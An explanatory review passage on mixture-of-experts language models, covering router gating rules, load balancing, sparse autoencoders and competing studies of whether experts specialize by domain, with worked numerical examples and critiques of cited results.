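# Sparse dictionary features and expert specialization in mixture-of-experts language models

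## Experts, routers, features and sparse autoencoders

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a transformer in which some or all of the feed-forward layers contain many separate networks, called experts. A small component called the router selects only a few experts to process each token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers use this design because it lets them add parameters without adding much computation per token, whereas in a dense model every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the idea to the early 1990s, when an expert was an entire network. It traces the routing scheme that many later models follow to a 2017 paper by Shazeer and colleagues.

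Features are the properties of the input that a model represents, such as "this is Java code" or "this number is a year". When a model divides its work among experts, it might group related features in the same expert, or it might scatter them over many experts, so that each holds a mix of unrelated features. The word "expert" suggests the first arrangement, with one network for chemistry and another for French.

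A mixture-of-experts model has far too many features for each expert to handle only one. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described single layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B with dictionaries of 1,048,576 candidate features. Each layer has 128 experts, so an even split would give each expert about 8,000 features. The researchers chose the dictionary size, so it is not a count of the features the model represents, but any plausible number would leave each expert with many. It is still an open question whether the features that share an expert are related.

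### The layer equation

A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The feed-forward part of an MoE layer takes a vector x derived from the residual stream and returns

y = Σ g_j(x) E_j(x), summed over the selected experts j.

Here E_j(x) is the output of expert j, a vector of d numbers, and g_j(x) is the gate weight, a number that multiplies this output before the outputs are summed. The router has one learned vector w_j for each expert and computes a score h_j(x) = w_j · x. Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores and saves computation by never computing the outputs of the others.

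Models differ in how they turn scores into gate weights. OLMoE-1B-7B, a fully open model, applies a softmax over all the experts and uses the selected experts' probabilities unchanged as gate weights, which add up to less than 1 (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoE*). Mixtral 8x7B applies the softmax to the top k scores only, so its gate weights always add up to 1 (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). DeepSeek-V3 passes each score through a sigmoid and then divides by the total over the selected experts (DeepSeek-AI, 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*). The choice of rule affects measurements of contributions, because OLMoE's rule shrinks the whole output when the router spreads its probability widely, while the other two do not.

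Inside, an expert is an ordinary feed-forward network, only smaller in many models. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual form:

E(x) = W_down (W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x)).

Two matrices, W_up and W_gate, each map x to a list of numbers, which may be longer or shorter than x. The expert applies an activation function, Act, to the list from W_gate, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙). Each product is the activation of one neuron. W_down maps these activations back to d coordinates, so the expert's output is a sum of fixed directions, one per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation. (W_gate is part of the expert and is unrelated to the router's gate weights.) A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons, a DeepSeek-V3 expert has 2,048 and an OLMoE expert has 1,024.

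Routing separates the experts' computation, but these equations put their outputs in the same space. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) points out that every selected expert in a standard MoE layer can write to all d coordinates.

### One token through four experts

Suppose d = 2 and a layer has four experts, A to D, two of which are active for each token. A token arrives with x = (2, 1).

| Expert | Router vector | Score | Softmax over all four | Gate weight if the two must sum to 1 | Expert's output |
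| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 | (1, 3) |
| C | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | not selected | not computed |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | not selected | not computed |

With Mixtral's rule, the layer returns 0.731 × (2, 0) + 0.269 × (1, 3) = (1.731, 0.807). With OLMoE's rule, the weights would be 0.644 and 0.237, giving (1.525, 0.711), a vector in the same direction but about 12% shorter.

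The second coordinate of the output comes entirely from B, although B has little more than a quarter of the gate weight. If that coordinate carried a feature, B would be its only source for this token, but ranking the experts by gate weight would put A first. Real models also show a gap between which experts are selected and what they contribute.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Some designs add shared experts, which process every token without routing. DeepSeek-V3 has one in each MoE layer and adds its output to the sum without a gate weight. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes shared experts as a way to reduce redundant knowledge among the routed experts. If every token needs something, a shared expert can supply it, so the routed experts need not each learn a copy. Widely useful features would then tend to be in the shared experts.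 The benefit is disputed, though. Muennighoff and colleagues tried shared experts, found them ineffective, and left them out of OLMoE.

Routing also has a failure of its own. Left alone, a router can collapse onto a few favourites, and the neglected experts then get too little training to be worth selecting. There is a hardware reason to avoid this too, because developers place experts on different processors, and an uneven load leaves some of these waiting. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* writes it as

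L_bal = α Σ f_i P_i, summed over all N routed experts.

For a set of T tokens, f_i is the number of tokens that go to expert i, multiplied by N/(kT), which makes it 1 for every expert when the load is even. P_i is expert i's average share of the router's scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If every token resembled the one in the example, f would be 2 for A and B and 0 for C and D, and the sum would be 2 × (0.644 + 0.237) = 1.76, compared with exactly 1 for an even load. Because f_i does not change smoothly with the router's parameters, training acts through P_i. Each P_i is multiplied by f_i, so the penalty is strongest on the scores of the busiest experts.

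OLMoE used a load-balancing loss with a weight of 0.01. DeepSeek-AI used a weight of only 0.0001, applied the loss within each sequence, and relied mainly on a bias for each expert that affects whether the expert is selected but not its gate weight. After every step, the training procedure slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. Both the loss and the bias can send a token to an expert for reasons unrelated to the token's content.

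Most of the evidence on experts and features comes from models that differ widely in their number of experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives the figures for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and Zhuo and colleagues give those for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Routing sparsity is the ratio of active experts to all experts, so a lower ratio means sparser routing.

| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Active per token | Routing sparsity | Source |
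| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Jiang and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.125 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0.125 | Lasy and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.063 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 (plus 1 shared) | 8 (plus the shared one) | 0.031 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |

DeepSeek-V3's ratio covers only the routed experts, and its first three layers are dense. The number of possible expert combinations grows much faster than the number of experts. Muennighoff and colleagues calculate that choosing 2 experts from 8 allows 28 combinations, while choosing 8 from 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. A finding about single experts in Mixtral therefore may not apply to a model with many small experts.

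### Features and superposition

Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in activation space. A model represents "Java code", for example, to the degree that its activation vector extends along a particular direction. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, rather than monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one. Researchers therefore can't identify a network's features just by listing its neurons.

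The standard explanation is superposition. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), networks appear to encode more concepts than they have dimensions, as directions that overlap. In a plane, for example, two features fit at right angles with no overlap. Three fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart, say at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the feature at (1, 0) is active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the negative values and leaves the right answer. When the features at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87) are both active with strength 1, each measures only 0.5. The overlap therefore causes little error as long as features seldom occur together, and more as they coincide more often. Each coordinate also depends on more than one feature,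 so a neuron aligned with the horizontal axis would react to all three.

Not all interpretability researchers accept the assumption that features are directions. Lasy and colleagues list structures that fit it badly, including features that need several dimensions and features arranged in hierarchies. They also argue that the assumption is less of a concern for routing, because a router is usually a single linear map, so its scores can depend only on information that a linear map can extract from x.

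### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations in order to undo superposition. Most of the work on MoE models uses the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed for language models at OpenAI. For an activation vector a with d entries it computes

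z = TopK(W_enc (a − b_pre)) and â = W_dec z + b_pre,

and training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the copy, ‖a − â‖².

The SAE subtracts a learned offset b_pre from the activation, and its encoder W_enc compares the result with n directions, where n is much larger than d. TopK keeps the s largest of the resulting values and sets the rest to zero. (The SAE literature often calls s k as well, but it is unrelated to the router's k.) Each surviving entry of z is an active latent. The decoder W_dec has one column per latent, and these columns form the learned dictionary. The copy â is the sum of the active columns, each scaled by the strength of its latent. Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity with a penalty on the total activation, which also shrank every active latent towards zero. TopK doesn't need this penalty because it fixes the number of active latents directly.

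An SAE is trained without concept labels. The hope is that if it must rebuild each activation from a few pieces, the pieces that work best will be the model's own features. A latent is therefore an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can fail. Many latents may die, meaning they stop activating on any input. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Good reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether the latents match the model's features. An SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by memorizing each one, but its dictionary would be useless.

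An SAE's reconstruction of a model's activations also loses information, though how much depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of the original activations. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance on a common measure that uses deleting the activations as its baseline. But the prediction loss was only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The second comparison seems more informative because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. An SAE's latents can therefore give a useful picture of a layer and still miss much of what it does.

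People cannot interpret a million latents by hand, so researchers use automatic interpretation. They give a language model passages on which a latent activates and have it write a description of the latent. They can then score the description by how well it predicts the latent's activation on held-out passages.

### Where an autoencoder can attach

An SAE can take its input from several points around an MoE layer, and the point chosen determines which questions about experts researchers can use it to answer.

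The residual stream is the most common place to use SAEs. Lasy and colleagues used them there for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, reading the vector just before the layer's attention block. That vector contains everything the earlier layers have written, so the dictionary covers a wide range of features, and researchers can test which of them correlate with the selection of a given expert. But the residual stream adds these layers' contributions together, so a latent alone does not reveal which expert produced it. The attention block also adds information, some of it from other tokens, before the router computes its scores. A match between these latents and the router's choice therefore shows that they can predict the choice, but not how the router computes it.

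An SAE on the router's own input would come closer. Since h_j = w_j · x, putting the SAE's copy in place of x gives

h_j ≈ Σ z_i (w_j · d_i) + w_j · b_pre,

where d_i is the dictionary direction of latent i. Each latent adds a definite amount to the score of each expert, and the only gap is the reconstruction error. That would answer why a token goes to an expert. It would leave open what the expert does with the token.

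An SAE trained inside an expert, on the vector of neuron activations before W_down, could separate features that share neurons within that expert. However, this requires a separate dictionary for every expert, and each dictionary can learn only from the tokens routed to its expert, on average one in sixteen in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The latents of one expert have no built-in counterparts in another, so checking whether two experts have the same feature takes an extra matching step. The gate weight is also applied after this point, so a latent that is strong inside an expert with a low gate weight may have little effect on the layer's output.

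Zhuo and colleagues attached their SAEs to that output. Because y is a sum over experts, the encoder's value for latent i, before TopK, splits exactly into one term per selected expert:

w_i · y + b_i = Σ g_j (w_i · E_j(x)) + b_i,

with w_i now standing for the latent's encoder direction and b_i for its bias. In the example above, a latent with the direction (0, 1) and no bias would have the value 0.807, all of it from B. This shows which experts write a feature and how much each of them adds. It does not show why the router selected them, or whether one neuron or five hundred did the work inside. The exactness deserves some caution as well: the equation holds for any direction whatever, a meaningless one included, so it does nothing to confirm that the latent is a real feature.

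Everything above applies to one model at a time. Comparing an MoE model with a dense one requires another tool, such as a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of both models from one shared set of latents.

### What "specialization" can mean

Researchers who say that experts specialize may be referring to any of several measurements. The oldest is a count of the tokens an expert receives. Jiang and colleagues sorted text by source, such as biology abstracts or computer code, and recorded how often Mixtral's router sent tokens from each source to each expert. Zhuo and colleagues object that such counts depend on categories the analyst chose beforehand and treat an expert with a tiny gate weight the same as one with a large weight.

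An expert's specialization can also mean the features that predict its selection. Lasy and colleagues study specialization in this sense, using SAE latents instead of labels such as "biology". This definition still describes the router. Specialization can also mean what an expert's neurons respond to, which describes the computation inside the expert, or which features the expert writes, which describes its output. Zhuo and colleagues use the output definition.

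An expert can be specialized in one of these senses and not in another. If an expert receives both Java code and recipes, its tokens are mixed, and so are the features that predict its selection. Every neuron in it could still be monosemantic, with half responding only to Java and the other half only to recipes. Lasy and colleagues argue more generally that the weights of an expert may represent its features cleanly while the decision to route to it remains polysemantic. They conclude that an expert serves a collection of unrelated fine-grained features rather than one coherent domain, which they call superposed specialization. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that experts do specialize by domain, with one expert for Java and another for front-end web code. Both conclusions could be right, because Lasy and colleagues describe what brings tokens to an expert in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, while Zhuo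 and colleagues describe what experts add to the output in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

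## How the router chooses experts and what selection counts show

Studies that count the router's selections disagree about whether experts specialize. They compare the share of each source's tokens that an expert receives with the share it would receive under random routing. This baseline is the fraction of the layer's experts that the router selects for each token, which is 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. An expert that receives 25% of all biology tokens would therefore be at twice the baseline in OLMoE but exactly at the baseline in Mixtral.

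### Token patterns and domain patterns

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* that most early studies found routing followed individual tokens more than topics. In encoder-decoder models from 2022 with 32 experts in each sparse layer, some encoder experts received mostly punctuation, and others received verbs, proper names or numbers. These examples were hand-picked, and many other experts showed no clear pattern. The experts in a multilingual version did not specialize by language either. One handled both the English "for" and the French "pour".

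Jiang and colleagues looked for experts in Mixtral that specialize by topic and found almost none. They counted how often the router selected each expert in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer, using subsets of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. The distributions for physics and mathematics papers from ArXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar. Only synthetic mathematics problems had a slightly different distribution. The patterns they did see seemed to follow syntax more than topic. For example, the router always sent the indentation in code to the same experts.

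Consecutive tokens in Mixtral also tended to share experts. With random routing, they would have the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues measured about 14% in the first layer, 24–28% in the middle layer and 20–26% in the last. Consecutive tokens are usually different words, so something besides the word must influence routing in the later layers.

*OpenMoE* (2024) reports a stronger dependence on the token. The researchers measured how unevenly the router distributed each vocabulary token across the experts. Most tokens went disproportionately to certain experts, which they called context-independent routing. They also listed each expert's most common tokens, which were mainly punctuation, digits and short words such as "the" and "of". These lists are weak evidence of specialization because frequent tokens dominate them. For example, the newline character is among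 the top tokens for nine of the ten experts numbered 0 to 9.

Later models gave different results. Muennighoff and colleagues compared OLMoE with Mixtral by recording how often tokens from each domain went to each expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, cite that comparison and a similar one in DeepSeek-V3's technical report as evidence that text from different domains activates markedly different experts. They treat Mixtral as an exception and suspect that its developers initialized its experts from a single dense model, which would have made the experts alike at the start. Olson and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the early models in general, that 8 to 32 experts are too few for fine distinctions.

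Counts from the same kind of corpus can still look similar across subsets. Lasy and colleagues used about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile subsets and found that, for most expert-subset pairs, the expert was selected no more often than in the corpus as a whole. But if most pairs are below average, others must be above it, so a few experts could still be selected much more often on particular subsets.

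### Does meaning affect routing?

Domain counts can't separate the effects of meaning and vocabulary, because Java code and recipes contain different words. Olson and colleagues designed two experiments that keep part of the text fixed. In the first, they used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. Some pairs use the word in the same sense, and others use it in different senses, such as carrying equipment and sound carrying over water. In the second, they changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence. For example, they replaced "glorious" with either "splendid", which preserves the meaning, or "notable", which changes it.

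They then measured how many experts the router selected in both versions, corrected for chance. If two random selections of k experts from N share k²/N on average, and the actual number shared is o, the score is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N).

The overlap score is 1 when two inputs select the same experts and 0 when their overlap equals the amount expected by chance. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average. If two inputs share 5 experts, the score is (5 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.61.

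The overlap was higher when the meaning was the same in all six models tested, from the DeepSeek, Mixtral and Llama 4 families. Chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001 in the first experiment and p < 0.0001 in the second). However, the effect was small. The scores differed by roughly 0.06 at most, which in DeepSeek-R1 is less than half an expert out of eight. The effect was largest in the middle layers and generally stronger in larger models. The prompts also asked the model to define the target word, which may have made its meaning more prominent than it would be in ordinary text.

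Even so, the result shows that routing does not depend on the token alone. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same in gpt-oss-20b when they placed the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The experts selected in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the context-independent routing in OpenMoE to insufficient training.

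### Similar hidden states, similar scores

Both the token and its context affect the router's choice because the router's only input is the hidden state, the vector x that represents a token at that layer. In early layers, x depends mostly on the token itself. Attention then adds information from the surrounding text, layer by layer. Since the router is linear, a small change in x can change the scores only by a limited amount.

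Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick express this as their Proposition 1. Let R be the router's matrix, with the vectors w_j as its rows, so that R x lists the scores of all the experts. For any two tokens a and b,

‖R x_a − R x_b‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(x_a − x_b)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(x_a − x_b)‖.

Π projects a vector onto the main directions of the hidden states, which account for most of their size in a body of text, and I − Π keeps the remainder. ‖RΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in those directions. If the remainder is small, the last term is close to zero, and tokens that are close along the main directions must have similar scores.

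The inequality gives only an upper limit, and a large limit does not imply a large value. Suppose d = 2 and a layer has two experts with router vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the second coordinate does not affect either score. If Π covers both dimensions, the last term is zero and ‖RΠ‖ is √2, or about 1.41. A token at (1, 0) has scores of 1 and −1. The table compares this token with three others.

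| Other token | Its scores | Distance from (1, 0) | Upper limit on score distance | Actual score distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.1, 0.1) | 1.1, −1.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| (1, 5) | 1, −1 | 5 | 7.07 | 0 |
| (−4, 0) | −4, 4 | 5 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

The last two tokens are equally far from (1, 0), but one has exactly the same scores as (1, 0) and the other goes to the opposite expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found this pattern in five pretrained models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. In their abstract, they call hidden-state similarity both necessary and sufficient for similar expert usage, but these results support only the claim that it is sufficient.

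Even "sufficient" needs a qualification, because the proposition limits the distance between scores, but top-k routing has sharp boundaries, so a small difference in scores can change which experts the router selects. In the example, tokens at (0.05, 0) and (−0.05, 0) are almost identical but go to different experts. When the researchers removed the weaker directions from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, the highest-scoring expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-place expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. A count that treats all the selected experts equally therefore includes many choices that were close to a tie.

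The same relation held for whole passages. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that passages with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Two passages from different collections had less similar hidden states than two from the same collection. This would explain why counts sorted by domain often show that some experts are selected more in some domains than in others.

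### How load balancing changes the choice

A load-balancing loss also affects which preferences a router can learn, and the effect depends on which tokens developers use to measure the load. Suppose a layer has two experts, selects one per token, and trains on text that is half Java and half recipes. A router that sends all the Java to expert A and all the recipes to expert B is balanced over the whole mixture, so the sum Σ f_i P_i is 1, the value for an even load. In a batch of only Java, the same router has f = 2 for A and 0 for B, and the sum is close to 2. The loss would then push the router to split the Java between the experts.

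*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most open-source training software creates this second situation. Developers divide each training batch among many processors, and the software computes the loss separately on each processor's share, called a micro-batch. A micro-batch often holds only a few sequences, which may all come from one domain. The developers of the 2022 multilingual model similarly balanced the load within groups of two to four sequences, which forced every expert to handle every language.

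Qiu and colleagues trained models with micro-batch balancing and with global-batch balancing, which adds up the expert counts across processors before computing the loss. No expert received more than 15% of the tokens from code or mathematics with micro-batch balancing, but many received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens with global-batch balancing. Global-batch balancing also improved the models' performance. In the smallest model, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.167 to 8.038.

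A global batch is larger and more varied than a micro-batch, so either property could be responsible. To separate them, Qiu and colleagues computed the expert frequencies on a random sample from the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the whole global batch. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the number of tokens, at least for performance.

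Proposition 2 of Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggests why variety would matter for specialization. They write each hidden state in a batch as

x_i = μ + ξ_i,

where μ is a part that all the tokens share and ξ_i is what distinguishes token i. They prove that a router that minimizes a simplified balancing loss must satisfy Rμ ≈ c(1, 1, …, 1) for some number c. In other words, the shared part adds the same amount to every expert's score, so it has no effect on the softmax or on which experts are in the top k. If μ favoured one expert, every token in the batch would lean towards that expert and the load would be uneven.

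In a batch of only Java code, μ includes whatever the hidden states of Java tokens have in common. The loss therefore discourages the router from using that shared property to send Java tokens to a particular expert. In a varied batch, the property differs between tokens and is part of ξ_i, so the router can use it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer this as a possible explanation of Qiu and colleagues' result, but they did not train models to test it. Their proof also assumes small scores and a router trained only for balance, so they expect real routers to weaken the shared part without removing it.

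In their measurements of gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states within a text become more alike in deeper layers, and the router gives little weight to their shared direction. They did not see this suppression in Trinity Mini or Moonlight, whose developers balanced the load without such a loss. This suggests that the balancing loss causes the suppression, but the developers of both models also used a different optimizer, Muon. In addition, Trinity Mini's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router may have had less to suppress.

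### Routing that people cannot read

If routing follows hidden states, a person who knows what a text is about might still fail to predict which experts the router will choose for it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick present three such cases.

One study examined which experts three MoE models activated on solutions that 60 other language models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. For each solution, the study took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections, then compared sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Sets for different writers' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%. This was no higher than the overlap between one writer's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one writer's repeated solutions to the same question.

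This result shows that a writer's style can affect routing as much as the question does. It is weaker evidence against domain specialization, because all 30 questions were competition mathematics. An expert specialized in mathematics would be active in every solution and raise all the overlaps equally. A fair test of domain specialization would need problems from other subjects, such as law or chemistry.

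In the second case, the researchers gave Ling-mini, another MoE model, pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain one concept in plain language and in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts for both prompts in a pair. Once it began to answer, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others, and nothing in the routing on the prompts indicated which would happen. A study that records routing only on prompts can therefore miss differences that appear in the answers.

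In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, two unrelated prompts, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, activated the same experts. The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on answers. The researchers suggest that the last layers mainly prepare the model's next output, and that gpt-oss-20b begins its answers in much the same way regardless of the prompt. An instruction-tuned model without a reasoning stage did not show a comparable overlap in experts between prompts.

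### Does a geometric cause rule out specialization?

Geometric and semantic explanations of expert specialization are compatible, although the title of their paper calls specialization a myth. If "this is Java code" is a direction in the hidden states, a router vector along that direction will select its expert for Java. This explanation is both geometric and semantic, because the router measures a direction that represents Java. In the small effects that Olson and colleagues found, for example, a change of meaning alters the hidden state, which changes the routing.

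Proposition 1 is also a weak constraint. Any function that changes gradually, including a classifier that identifies Java perfectly, gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The proposition therefore doesn't establish which distinctions in the hidden state the router uses.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick go further and conclude that specialization is a property of the representation space, not the routing architecture. That seems too strong. In the two-expert example, router vectors of (0, 1) and (0, −1) would sort the same hidden states differently. Training determines which directions a router uses, as their own Proposition 2 shows for the balancing loss. The hidden states and the router also develop together, so neither simply causes the other.

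They have better support for their more modest conclusion that understanding expert selection is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, and that similar hidden states need not correspond to what people judge similar. The problem then becomes identifying the features in hidden states, which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can do at least approximately. In a small-scale test, Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on DeepSeek-R1's activations before routing and found a latent that was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt". The router most often sent this pattern to a small group of experts. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows a routing preference that a list of topics would miss.

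### Experts that every domain uses

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether some experts serve all domains in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and ranked the experts in each domain by average routing weight. The top experts were largely the same across domains, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. Two sets of eight experts that share seven have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so a typical pair of domains in OLMoE or Qwen3-30B-A3B shared seven or all eight of their top experts.

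They call the most stable of these experts a standing committee. An expert qualifies if it ranks in the top k for more than 80% of the domains and no other candidate beats it on both average rank and consistency of rank. The committees had one to five members and received 14% to 70.5% of the routing weight, depending on the model and layer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had committees even though it has two shared experts.

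These figures probably overstate how much ordinary text depends on a few experts, because the researchers by default recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts may end in much the same way in every subject, and the model's next step is always to give an answer. One expert held 21.5% of the weight in OLMoE's first layer, which would be surprising over all tokens in a model trained with a balancing loss, but is much less surprising at a single position in similar prompts. One of the researchers' tables is also inconsistent with their definition of the weights. It lists averages of 0.88, 0.83 and 0.80 for three experts in the same layer, although the weights of all the experts in a layer must add up to 1.

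A second test partly addresses the concern about multiple-choice prompts. Using 1,000 web texts in ten languages, Wang, Xu and colleagues again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which received 12% to 66% of the weight. They also blocked the committee experts in single layers of that model. In the layers they highlight, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the share of prompts with no answer rose from 0.03 to at least 0.36. These experts clearly matter, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not block an equal number of randomly chosen experts, so the experiment can't show that the committee matters more than other experts with similar weight.

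They also propose that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while the other experts handle domain knowledge. Their evidence is that words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms had no stable experts. However, they counted a link between a word and an expert only if the link appeared in at least three domains. Chemical symbols and financial jargon seldom occur in three domains, so this rule would exclude most technical terms even if each had its own expert.

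Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, also found that general experts dominate, but they looked for exceptions. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE on emotion recognition, MMLU and school mathematics. Their measure of a domain expert is

S = (1 − H) · A,

where A is how often the router selects the expert in that domain and H is the average of −p log p, with p the expert's weight among those selected. They intend a low H to mean that the router is certain. But −p log p is small at both extremes: with natural logarithms, it is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.05 when p is 0.01. An expert that the router often selects with almost no weight can therefore score nearly as well as one that dominates the output. The score also covers one domain at a time, so an expert that is active everywhere can rank highly in all of them.

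Hu and colleagues define a second category, driver experts, by their effect on the output. They slightly change the router's scores for an expert and measure how much the model's predictions shift. This is a closer measure of an expert's contribution than a selection count. When they multiplied the scores of driver experts by a factor below 1, such as 0.8, DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy in mathematics fell from 0.846 to 0.758. The same change to domain experts lowered it only to 0.813.

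Raising the scores improved accuracy, but the reported mathematics results for domain and driver experts are identical to four decimal places in all three models. Either the two groups contained the same experts or the table has an error. The results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen experts. They support the claim that some experts have more influence than others, but they are poor evidence that the influential experts specialize in a domain.

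### What counts leave out

Zhuo and colleagues criticize selection counts for ignoring gate weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues use average routing weights, which include gate weights but still describe the router's decision, not what the expert adds to the layer's output.

The choice of labels affects both measures. A Pile subset is a source of text, and one source can contain many subjects and styles. If one expert handled dates and another handled negation, both would be active at similar rates in law, biology and philosophy, and a count by source would show no specialization. Lasy and colleagues, who found little difference between subsets, say the real domains may cut across the subsets or depend on syntax. A clear difference between subsets is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect subject, vocabulary, formatting or language.

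Two domains can also use the same expert in different ways. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tests this by selecting the most important neurons for each domain. If domains differed only in routing, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain, and only the number selected from each expert would change. This assumption sets a minimum for how much the neurons selected for two domains should overlap. The actual selections depended on the domain more than routing alone could explain. With 6.25% or 12.5% of the neurons selected, one measure gave an overlap of 68–81% within a domain and 19–37% between domains. A standing committee could therefore include the same experts for law and chemistry even though the two domains rely on largely different neurons inside them.

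## Which dictionary features predict the choice of expert

Lasy and colleagues developed RouterInterp to describe what experts receive without using domain labels. It finds the SAE latents that best predict when the router selects an expert and turns them into a written description. In OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, latents predicted the router's choices fairly well, but the best predictors of a single expert came from many different topics.

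### Two ways to share out the features

Lasy and colleagues use the term "micro-domains" for fine-grained categories of text, such as "anatomy", "diseases" and "medical procedures" within the broad domain of "medical text". How the router groups micro-domains matters only because they outnumber the experts, so some experts have to handle more than one.

Under the domain specialization hypothesis, the router sends similar micro-domains to the same expert. Anatomy and diseases, for example, would share an expert, and a short phrase could describe it. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, the router sends largely unrelated micro-domains to the same expert. Lasy and colleagues describe one expert that was active on both C/C++ preprocessor directives and the names of spices and herbs.

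Their main reason to expect such mixtures is that, according to superposition theory, features can share neurons with little interference if they are seldom active together. Names of diseases and body parts often appear in the same passage, so an expert that handled both would often have to process them at once. Preprocessor directives and spices almost never appear together, so an expert could use the same neurons for both and in effect apply a different transformation to each. Load balancing over small batches would also favor such mixtures, because it spreads each topic over many experts.

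This argument leaves out a possible benefit of grouping related features. They may need similar processing, and an expert that received all of them could learn that processing once. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar meanings or tokens that need similar operations.

### How well latents predict selection

Lasy and colleagues first checked that latents carry information about routing. For each expert, they trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) to predict from a token's active latents whether the router selects that expert. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score,

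F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of predicted selections that are correct and the recall R is the share of actual selections that the classifier finds. Macro-F1 is the average over all experts. A classifier that always predicted selection would score about 0.22 for an expert that receives 12.5% of tokens.

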